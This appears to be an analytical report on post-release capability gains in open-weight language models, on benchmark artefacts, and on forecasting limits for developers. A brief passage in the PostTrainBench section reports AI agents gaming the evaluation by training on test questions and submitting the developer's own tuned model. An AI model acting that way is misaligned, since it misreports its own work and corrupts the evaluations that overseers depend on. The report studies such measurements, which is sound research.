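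DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run suggests how much improvement a developer could have found without a teacher model. The rise to 47.0% is a gain of 0.9 to 1.5 in log-odds, or about half of what distillation later achieved. To find that gain, a developer would have needed large-scale training with a method that few companies had working at the time. A smaller trial could easily have misled the developer, since DeepSeek's own early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

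If much of the gain is new ability passed on by a teacher, forecasters can't find it by testing the released weights. They would have to predict how good the available teachers will become and how close a student can get to them. After distillation from R1, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024, 3 below on MATH-500, and 9 below on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Anyone who had correctly predicted R1's scores could therefore have made a fairly good forecast for Qwen2.5-32B.

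However, a student can outscore its teacher. In NovaSky's tests, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond, while its teacher scored 52.5%. Other training methods can also improve a student after distillation. AceReason, a later project, applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7B distilled model and raised its AIME 2024 score from 51.3% to 71.0%.

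## How long after release do gains keep arriving?

OpenThoughts made its four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct between January and June 2025, four to nine months after Alibaba released the model, so their scores also show how fine-tunes of the same model improved over time.

In log-odds, the model's best score on AIME 2024 rose by 0.85, then by 1.32 and then by 0.37. On GPQA Diamond, the last gain (0.27) was more than twice the one before it (0.12), so the small last gain on AIME may not mean that progress was levelling off. The series ends there because the project's next effort, OpenThoughts-Agent, started from a different model, Qwen3.

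NVIDIA's researchers stopped working on gpt-oss-120b for a similar reason. After GenCluster, they moved on to GenCorrect and tested it on two of NVIDIA's own models.

Gains can still arrive more than a year after release. Fourteen months after Qwen3-32B came out, OpenThoughts-Agent beat the best earlier fine-tune of the model on agent benchmarks, though by only 3.9 points.

| Released weights | Test | Score as released | Best later scores |
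|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, September 2024 | AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 29.3% (4 months), 60.7% (7 months), 69.0% (9 months) |
| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | Seven agent benchmarks | 22.8% | 40.9% (earlier fine-tune), 44.8% (14 months) |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 2025 informatics olympiad | about 300 of 600 points | 447 points (2 months) |

None of the three has a clear upper limit. The last score in each row shows where the model stood when a team stopped working on it, so it is only a minimum for what the weights can do.

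### Giving the same base models to newer agents

Finding out whether old weights can still be improved requires people to keep trying. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by giving the same base models to successive AI agents. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all from 2025. In each run, an agent gets one model, one of seven target tests, internet access and ten hours on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. It receives no training data or starter code, so it has to find or make the data and write the training program before submitting a trained model. Each agent repeats this for all 28 pairs of model and test.

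The rules forbid training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Some agents broke both rules, for example by downloading the developer's own tuned version. A language model checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the untuned model's score.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models as published) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
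| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The gain over the untuned models rose from 2.4 points with Sonnet 4.5 to 15.7 with Opus 4.6, even though the weights were identical. The later ICML version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9%. Better agents can therefore find improvements in old weights that earlier agents missed. The trend is less regular than the table suggests, because Sonnet 4.5 is a smaller kind of model than the two Opus versions and had only one run per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.2 (20.2% compared with 21.4%).

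Gains varied widely between tests. Rank and colleagues weight each test by the inverse of the gap between the untuned and the official models, so the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% means that Opus 4.6 closed an average of 36% of that gap per test. It closed 89% on function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. It closed 61% on GPQA and between 9% and 31% on the other five tests. The GPQA result is less impressive than it sounds, because the untuned models scored 8.5%, often failing to answer in the required format, and the trained ones scored 25.5%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

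On average, the agents produced no post-release gain over the developers' own tuned versions, though they did produce gains on a few individual tests. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. Another trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for the official version.

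A misuser may need only one skill, so these exceptions matter more for risk than the average does. They are also cheap to look for, since each run costs up to $30 for the processor and roughly $25 in Opus 4.6 fees. At that price, a lack of human interest in an old model no longer means that nobody is improving it.

### An AI model edits Qwen3.5-0.8B

In November 2026, researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, without any training, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

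The model's main problem was that it got stuck. On 93% of the MATH-500 questions, it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and never gave an answer. Alibaba's own documentation warns of such loops. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from Astra's logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a piece of useful reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and recorded the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that each layer adds to. The average state on looping text minus the average on useful text, scaled to length 1, gives a "loop direction" u.
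2. Each layer has an output matrix, and what the layer adds to the state is a weighted sum of that matrix's columns. The product u·w measures how strongly a column w pushes the state towards looping.
3. Astra replaced w with w − α(u·w)u. With α at 1, the column's push towards looping disappears. Astra set α to 6, which turns the push into one five times as strong in the opposite direction.
4. It did this for the 64 columns in each of two layers that pushed hardest towards looping. That makes 2 × 64 × 1,024, or 131,072 changed weights.

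On practice problems, the final edit raised accuracy from about 9% to 55%, while a similar edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%, so the loop direction was the right target. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that ran into the token limit fell to 33% after the edit. Maier also notes that Astra had only one try at each budget. The 48.1% came from a try with 50 runs of the model on batches of practice text, and a separate try with 25 runs reached only 14.1%.

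Maier concludes that the edit helped by stopping loops and added no mathematical ability. A result from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, supports this view: Astra could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Maier also complained that nobody had compared the edit with simpler ways of stopping loops, but such a comparison soon appeared.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) made that comparison in *Steering Out of the Loop*. In their tests, the edit raised MATH-500 accuracy from 7.6% to 51.7%, while switching off the model's thinking mode, with no change to the weights, raised it to 48.6%. The edit's gain over the default score is 2.6 in log-odds, one of the largest on record for any open model, but its gain over the score with thinking mode off, which Alibaba could have got by changing that one setting, is only 0.12. The default score was also lowered by the MIT protocol's sampling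 temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.6. Changing only the temperature, to the 1.0 that Alibaba recommends, gives 17.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edited model could solve problems that the original could not. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the original model looped in all four attempts and tried eight ways of stopping the loops without changing the weights, drawing four samples per problem with each method. The original model solved most of the problems at least once in these 32 samples, and those problems accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers on the 426.

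That percentage is weak evidence on its own. A version of Qwen3.5-0.8B that had learned from the much stronger Qwen3.5-9B scored 97.2% to 97.4% on the same measure, so the measure can barely detect new ability on MATH-500. A second comparison worked better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It used only problems that the original model had not solved in its 32 samples, and compared how many each changed model solved with how many the original solved with thinking off. The version taught by the larger model solved 13 more than the original, so this method can detect added ability. The version with Astra's edit solved 18 fewer than the original.

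Astra's edit made single answers more reliable. It beat the best of the eight alternatives by 3.1 points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. A majority vote over several answers with thinking off, using no more tokens, caught up on MATH-500 and GSM8K but stayed 9.4 points behind on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

### A month of follow-up edits

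Other people improved on the edit within weeks. Barry noticed that Astra had spent most of its ten hours choosing which columns to change and by how much. He could write that choice as a standard optimisation problem and solve it in minutes. His version changed an eighth as many weights and scored 51.7% in a test where Astra's edit scored 50.9%. When he also used a simple repetition detector to find the loop direction, so that no language model was involved, he still got 47.8%. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) stopped the loops with small edits found by ordinary gradient training, in experiments that cost about $49 in total.

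The highest score came from a replication with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported in Kundu (2026), *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Claude raised the model's score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 runs on practice problems, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. It changed the output layer to make the model's word choices more random and to alter how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its thinking. The added randomness alone gives a score of 20.9% to 22.1%, so almost a third of the improvement is equivalent to a change of temperature.

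For this one model, the record rose from 48.1% to 58.1% in November. Some of that increase is due to differences in testing, since Astra's edit scored about 51% when other people measured it. The best edit adds about 10 points compared with switching thinking off.

The large gain came late because nobody had looked for it. Barry's methods would have worked on the day of release, unlike the distillation of Qwen2.5, which wasn't possible until suitable teacher models existed. A developer who tried a few settings before release would have found most of the improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B in an afternoon.

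Larger models loop less often, so there is less to repair. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B examine and edit its own weights, again without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 0.28 in log-odds, and fewer of its answers hit the token limit. In five of the first eight sessions under the final procedure, the model withdrew its edit after a check on held-out problems. Smaller versions could not improve themselves this way, and the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

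### Do newer models make old weights irrelevant?

Late gains may seem unimportant if better open models are already available. A few more points from Qwen2.5-7B, for example, matter little to someone who can download a much better model for free. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) support this argument. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a general index.

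| Open-weight model | Days behind proprietary models at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

An unchanged model falls one more day behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. An older model has to keep improving just to stop the gap from growing, and the series above show that people seldom keep improving one for long.

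The argument is strongest when the gains come from an open-weight teacher model. OpenThoughts-Agent trained Qwen3 on outputs from GLM-4.7, which anyone could have downloaded and used as an agent directly. In such cases, the improved older model adds little for a misuser except lower running costs.

The newest flagship does not replace a small old model for somebody with little hardware, though. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs a server full of expensive processors, while Qwen3-8B runs on a single one. The right comparison in that case is with the newest model of similar size. Raschka's index also measures general ability, but a specialised version can get far ahead of its official release on one skill, as Gemma-3-4B's 89% on function calling shows. A dangerous skill could be just as narrow.

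He also compares open models with proprietary ones, whose owners can watch for misuse and close accounts. If a dangerous ability is available only through proprietary models, an old open model that gains it adds risk even though the ability isn't new.

The risk that a late gain adds therefore depends on what else people can use at the time, but the forecast error doesn't. If Alibaba had predicted in September 2024 that nobody would get Qwen2.5-7B above 50% on AIME 2024, that prediction would have been proved wrong by April 2025, whatever other models had come out in between.

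## How much of a reported gain is real?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems 64 times with the same settings. The average score was 71.8%, but single runs ranged from 60.0% to 83.3% because the model picks its words partly at random. Someone who took the worst run as the release score and the best as a later result would report a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, even though the weights had not changed. That is as large as OpenThoughts-Agent's gain for Qwen3-8B.

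### Noise on a 30-question test

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is the typical distance between the score and what the model would get on a very large set of similar questions. With p at 0.718 and n at 30, it is 8.2 points. The 64 runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, because they all used the same 30 problems and the model solves some of those problems nearly every time. The 8.2 points also include the luck of which problems the organisers set.

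Averaging 64 runs reduces the error from random variation between runs to 0.7 points, but leaves about 6 points of uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Even on the same questions, a handful of runs may be too few to give a stable score. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 in three tests that each averaged eight answers per problem.

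A comparison of two single runs has an error of √2 × 5.3, or 7.5 points, so a difference of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. The 46 to 56 points that distillation added to Qwen2.5-32B far exceed this, but many smaller gains do not. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested nine models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Only one, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across benchmarks. Another, Open-RS, showed no significant improvement, although its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points.

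Gains held up much better in fine-tunes trained on reasoning written by stronger models. OpenThinker2, from the OpenThoughts project, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 in the retest, compared with 12.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

### Weak baselines

Noise can make a measured gain too large or too small, but an unsuitable prompt or scoring program at release makes later gains look too large. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of the scoring program. Base models and their reinforcement-learning successors answered the same questions, and Lyu scored each answer twice. The first scoring used programs copied from public code, most of which look first for an answer inside a box, a format common in mathematical training data. The second used a program that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

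A base model and its trained version both correctly chose option B on one question, but the base model wrote its answer in a sentence, and a scoring program that reads only boxed answers marked it wrong. Across four pairs of 7B models and three general multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public scoring programs and 4.0 with a fairer one, so 82% of the gain came from a change in answer format. When language models read the answers instead, format accounted for 77% of the gain. For a 32B pair trained with another method, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu chose which programs to apply to which tests, so the 82% does not measure the error in any published result.

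The same thing happened in two of the cases described earlier:

| Comparison | Gain as first measured | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on four 7B models, multiple-choice tests | 22.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Best agent in PostTrainBench | 15.7 points | 5.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, MATH-500 | 44.1 points | 3.1 points |

The correction in the second row is to give the untuned models a few worked examples in the prompt, a setup Rank and colleagues tested alongside their agents. The correction in the third row is to turn off the original model's thinking mode.

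Published papers can also overstate gains by using a starting score that is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most gave starting scores well below those in Alibaba's own releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the original model's score when properly tested. One of the seven, "Spurious Rewards", reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, from a start of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before training, about 15 points higher. The reported gains may not be overstated by the full 15 points, because a better test might have raised the trained model's score too, and Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models.

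The problem also occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard methods. According to the review, 60 of them understated how well the standard methods perform.

Differences between test set-ups can also look like gains. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond in tests by OpenThoughts, 49.1% in tests by DeepSeek and 54.7% in tests by Zhu and colleagues. For the 54.7% score, the correct answer was always listed first, as it is by default in some testing software. Moving the answer or relabelling the options usually changed scores by more than 5 points. If a later score comes from different software than the release score, the difference between them may be due to the software rather than an improvement in the model.

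### Memorised questions and familiar tasks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, despite seeing only the first part. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any question exactly. Qwen2.5's pretraining data almost certainly included much of MATH-500, a problem known as contamination.

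Memorised test answers can distort a measured gain in either direction. If the model already recalls them at release, its release score is too high and later gains look too small. If later training makes it better at recalling them, the gain looks too large. Wu and colleagues found evidence of the second effect. Random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards did improve results on the new problems, so reinforcement learning can also produce real gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model. Training with incorrect rewards sharply raised Qwen3-8B's scores, while those of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 stayed low.

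A model can also get better at a benchmark by practising that kind of question, without ever seeing the questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K.

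They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests. Older models improved most, and some that had scored around chance level gained more than 10 points.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when each model's answer was taken to be the answer text it gave the highest probability. When the same questions came with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. This suggests they were better at multiple choice but probably didn't know much more. An old base model can therefore gain a lot from practice that takes little compute, but it may not improve at other types of task.

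In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tested the same idea without a separate practice set. Each model first does reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. In the original papers, fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost vanished after Wang and Heckel trained the base model and the fine-tunes this way, though DeepSeek's distilled model kept its lead.

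The result shows that most of the fine-tunes' gain was easy to get from the original weights, as Dang and Ngo found for decision models, while distillation from a strong teacher added more. It doesn't show that the fine-tunes gained nothing, since the base model caught up only through its own reinforcement learning.

### The best of many is partly luck

Suppose that n fine-tunes are equally good and each takes one noisy test. The winner will beat the average by σ · e(n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and e(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With the 5.3 points measured on AIME 2024, the winner's expected lead is:

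| Equally good fine-tunes | One run each | Average of 64 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 31 | 11.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 13.4 points | 1.7 points |

The formula predicts a 12.5-point gap between the best of Zhu and colleagues' 64 runs and the average, and the actual gap was 11.5 points.

In practice, fine-tunes differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, the real share of the lead is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²). When τ is 5 points, that share is 47% for single runs and 98% for averages of 64 runs.

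Repeating a benchmark more times doesn't show whether a fine-tune suits only that benchmark's questions. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the original model. On AIME 2025, it scored 7.8%, slightly below the original model's 8.7%.

A lucky training run produces a real gain for an open-weight model, unlike a lucky test score, which disappears when somebody repeats the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, but averaged only 30.8% on that test over all its runs and models. Anyone can keep the weights from the good run, and they should score close to 89% again.

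### Results that nobody publishes

People seldom publish failed attempts, which makes the typical gain look larger than it is. PostTrainBench does report them. Of its 22 agent set-ups, 16 scored lower than the untuned models did with worked examples in the prompt, and few of those 16 would normally have been published. Failed attempts matter less for a worst-case estimate, because they can't lower the best result. But a developer who takes a failed attempt as the model's limit may underestimate the possible gain.

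Successful fine-tunes can go unpublished too. A company may keep one for its own products, and someone who has trained a model to do harm has good reason to hide it. The best result achieved with a set of weights can therefore be higher than the best one recorded, and the difference can't be estimated well from public data.

Gains are also hard to see on saturated benchmarks, where most models already score near the maximum. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 94.1% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and DeepSeek reported 94.3% for the 32B version. On AIME 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured 54.4% for the 7B model and 71.8% for the 32B. A fine-tune that made the 7B model as good as the 32B one would hardly change its MATH-500 score, and converting the scores to log-odds wouldn't reveal the improvement.

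### When an artefact is still a forecast error

If a developer had decided that Qwen3.5-0.8B was safe to publish because it scored 7.6% on MATH-500, that estimate would have been 44.1 points too low, because users can both turn off the thinking mode and apply Astra's edit. Only 3.1 of those points should be credited to the edit. The weak baseline is therefore a flaw in measuring the edit's effect, but the full 44.1 points are a real forecast error for anyone who relied on the release score.

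The same applies to Lyu's base models, which already gave many right answers that the scoring programs missed. A person reading those answers would have found the models more capable than their scores implied.

A lucky test run is different, because nobody who downloads DeepSeek's 32B model can count on getting 83.3%. Memorised answers to an old exam don't help with new problems, and practice on the test task helps only to the extent that the user's own task resembles the test. Scoring a forecast fairly therefore means comparing the release figure as published, however poor the test behind it, with results from repeated runs of the later model on new questions.

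## Did limits fitted to earlier models hold for later ones?

A developer about to publish a model can estimate how much other people will improve it from what they have already achieved with similar models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a formal version of this idea. They took thousands of post-trained models, drew a curve near the top of their scores for each amount of pretraining compute, which they call a capability boundary, and checked whether models from the next few months stayed below it. They did this in hindsight, so it tests the method rather than any developer's forecast. Unlike a default score, though, a capability boundary gives a developer a number that later results can contradict.

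Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same six tests on about 5,000 open-weight models before closing it in March 2025. Three of the tests are GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the hardest level of MATH. The others are IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer; BBH, a mixture of hard reasoning puzzles; and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, some from as late as March 2026.

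### How the boundary is fitted

Each data point pairs a post-trained model's score with the compute used to pretrain its base model, so all fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B have the same compute and differ only in score. The boundary is meant to be the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed.

Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss to fit a boundary near the top of the points, rather than a curve through the middle. This loss gives more weight to models above the boundary than to models below it. If a model's score is y and the boundary is q, the loss is 0.98(y − q) when the model is above the boundary and 0.02(q − y) when it is below. A model 10 percentage points above the boundary adds 0.098 to the loss, and one 10 points below adds 0.002. Raising the boundary by a tiny amount d reduces the loss by 0.98d for every model above it and increases it by 0.02d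 for every model below. These changes cancel out when 49 models are below the boundary for each one above, which puts 98% of models below it.

The curve itself is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score the curve can take and y₀ + L the highest. The slope β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. A more flexible curve predicted the next period's models equally well, with an average loss of 0.00492 compared with 0.00493 for the sigmoid. A flat line that ignores compute had a loss of 0.00623. Knowing how much compute went into a model thus reduced the loss by only about a fifth.

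### Tests on the next period

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into one period up to June 2024 and three quarterly periods from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. They left out later models whose compute was outside the range of the earlier ones, so the tests don't measure how well the boundaries extrapolate to bigger models.

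The coverage error is the share of later models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. An error of minus 2 points means that 4% of models exceeded the boundary, twice as many as intended. The error can't be greater than plus 2 points, because no more than 100% of models can be at or below the boundary. A useless boundary set at a score of 100% would have an error of plus 2 points on every test.

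It is therefore easier to look at the share of models above the boundary, which the table gives for each test. I calculated these shares from the coverage errors in the paper's appendix. Zhang and colleagues report these errors separately for several ranges of compute, and the averages here give each range equal weight. The second column is the average share in the periods used for fitting.

| Benchmark | Fitted periods | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 |
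|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| MuSR | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| IFEval | 0.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

On the first four benchmarks, the average coverage error was always within 2 points, and fewer models exceeded the boundary than the method allows. On MATH Level 5, about twice as many models as intended exceeded the boundary in all three tests. IFEval had the worst single result, but its boundary held by early 2025.

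The boundaries were loose even for the models used to fit them. As the second column shows, only about 0.6% of those models were above the boundary, averaged over the six benchmarks. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues smoothed the pinball loss to make it easier to minimise. With their setting, a model 2 points below the boundary counts as about a quarter of a model above it, which raises the boundary. This looseness partly explains the good results on four benchmarks.

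Forecasts were also much worse for models in some compute ranges than the averages suggest. In the last test on MATH Level 5, 17.5% of models in a narrow range just below 3.7 × 10²³ operations exceeded the boundary, as did 9% of those in a range ending at 3.5 × 10²⁴. In each of the other six ranges, no more than 1.3% did.

Reasoning distillation can't explain most of the excess on mathematics, because the boundary was already failing in the summer of 2024, months before DeepSeek released R1. Memorised answers may explain some of the excess. MATH Level 5 comes from the same collection as MATH-500, which Qwen2.5 had partly memorised. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked answers in a different test, AIME 2025, by predicting 90 models' scores from their MATH-500 scores. Models released after the exam did slightly better than predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p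 = 0.15). This doesn't rule out leaks from MATH itself, since every model in the comparison was newer than MATH-500.

### Why four of the benchmarks held still

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks mostly to what each benchmark tests. They argue that post-training adds little to knowledge but a lot to mathematical reasoning and instruction following. Their comparison with untuned base models supports this. Base models score close to the boundary for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

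But BBH and MuSR are reasoning tests, and their boundaries hardly moved. Another explanation, which fits all six benchmarks, is how the leaderboard obtained answers. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, it took the listed option that the model rated most probable, without having the model write anything first. Training a model to reason at length can do little for its score on tests run this way. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the boundary failed, the model wrote out its answers.

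A boundary fitted to all four periods together gives 42.4% on GPQA at 10²⁴ operations, slightly more compute than Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B, one of the most popular small models. OpenThoughts' last fine-tune of that model scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond when allowed to reason before answering. The comparison is rough because GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, but the 11-point gap suggests that the boundary was stable partly because the test procedure didn't change. The boundary predicts later models' scores on the leaderboard's version of the test, not their best performance.

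### From 3% to 94% for models of one size

Each rolling test covers only the next period, which is three to six months for most of the data. Zhang and colleagues then refit the boundary, so errors don't build up. If a boundary rose by 5 points every quarter, each test would show the same small error, but the first boundary would be 15 points too low after three quarters. Improvements can come even later, as they did for Qwen3-32B.

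Another analysis in the paper covers the whole span. It combines the leaderboard with the newly tested models and makes the log-odds of the boundary depend on a model's number of parameters and its release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the results are:

| Benchmark | Boundary at the earliest date | Boundary at the latest date | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |
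| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |

Even on MMLU-Pro, which was stable by the rolling tests, the boundary more than tripled. The latest models include new families such as Qwen3, which were often trained on far more text than older models of the same size, so these are not post-release gains. The rise combines better base models with better post-training, and the analysis can't separate the two.

The early figures are also doubtful. The fit implies that at the start, a model's size made no difference to its MMLU-Pro boundary, which is hard to believe of a test of knowledge. Both the 3% and the 15% are points on a fitted curve at the edge of the data, where such curves are least reliable. The direction of the change is clear, but 6.2 is not a reliable figure for the typical forecast error.

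### Later fine-tunes of old base models

The rolling tests contain evidence about post-release gains because people kept fine-tuning old base models. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, was the base for 113 of the leaderboard models in the second period, 156 in the third and 197 in the fourth. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, was still the base for 49 in the fourth. If later fine-tunes of such models had regularly scored far above earlier ones, the boundaries would have failed more often than they did on the four stable benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues don't report results by the age of the base model, so we don't know how much of the excess on mathematics came from older base models.

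They come closer to separating the two with models released after the leaderboard closed. They plotted two groups of these models against the boundary fitted to January–March 2025. One group used base models that were already on the leaderboard, and the other came from new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. The old boundary stayed above the first group's best scores on all six benchmarks, and above the second group's on all but MATH Level 5. There, several models from the new families scored well above it, mainly those with the most pretraining compute.

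Up to a year after Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary, further fine-tunes of familiar base models had not clearly exceeded it, even on mathematics. For a developer, this is the most encouraging result in the paper. The evidence is weaker than it could be, though, because the paper shows the result in charts and doesn't count the models above the line. The researchers also chose most of the newly tested models for having many likes on Hugging Face, which leaves out obscure and unpublished fine-tunes.

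The charts also count OpenThinker among the new families, although OpenThoughts made OpenThinker models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, which was on the leaderboard. If some of the points far above the mathematics boundary are OpenThinker models, they show the kind of post-release gain that the other group seems to lack.

### A limit for 98% of models leaves out the best ones

If the boundary is perfectly calibrated, each new fine-tune has a 2% chance of exceeding it. About four of the 197 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B in early 2025 should then exceed it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁷, or 98%. So even with perfect calibration, a developer who treated the boundary as an upper bound on what anyone could do with the weights would almost certainly be wrong.

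To have an even chance of staying above the best of 197 independent fine-tunes, a developer would need to set a limit at roughly the 99.65% quantile, or the 99.97% quantile for 2,000 fine-tunes. Many fine-tunes are near-copies of one another, which lowers the effective number of attempts, but no base model on the leaderboard had enough derivatives to estimate such a quantile directly. The developer would also need to add a margin for uncertainty in the estimate, as statisticians do with tolerance limits.

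Zhang and colleagues had good reasons, given their purpose, not to model the maximum score. The highest score in a group grows with the number of models in it, so a curve fitted to the highest scores would partly reflect the number of attempts. It would also depend on outliers. A fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B called Benchmaxx scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models with the same base reached 36% and 8%. Its name suggests that it was trained on the tests, though the paper does not investigate this. A company deciding how much compute to buy should ignore Benchmaxx and plan for a score that a competent team can reliably reach.

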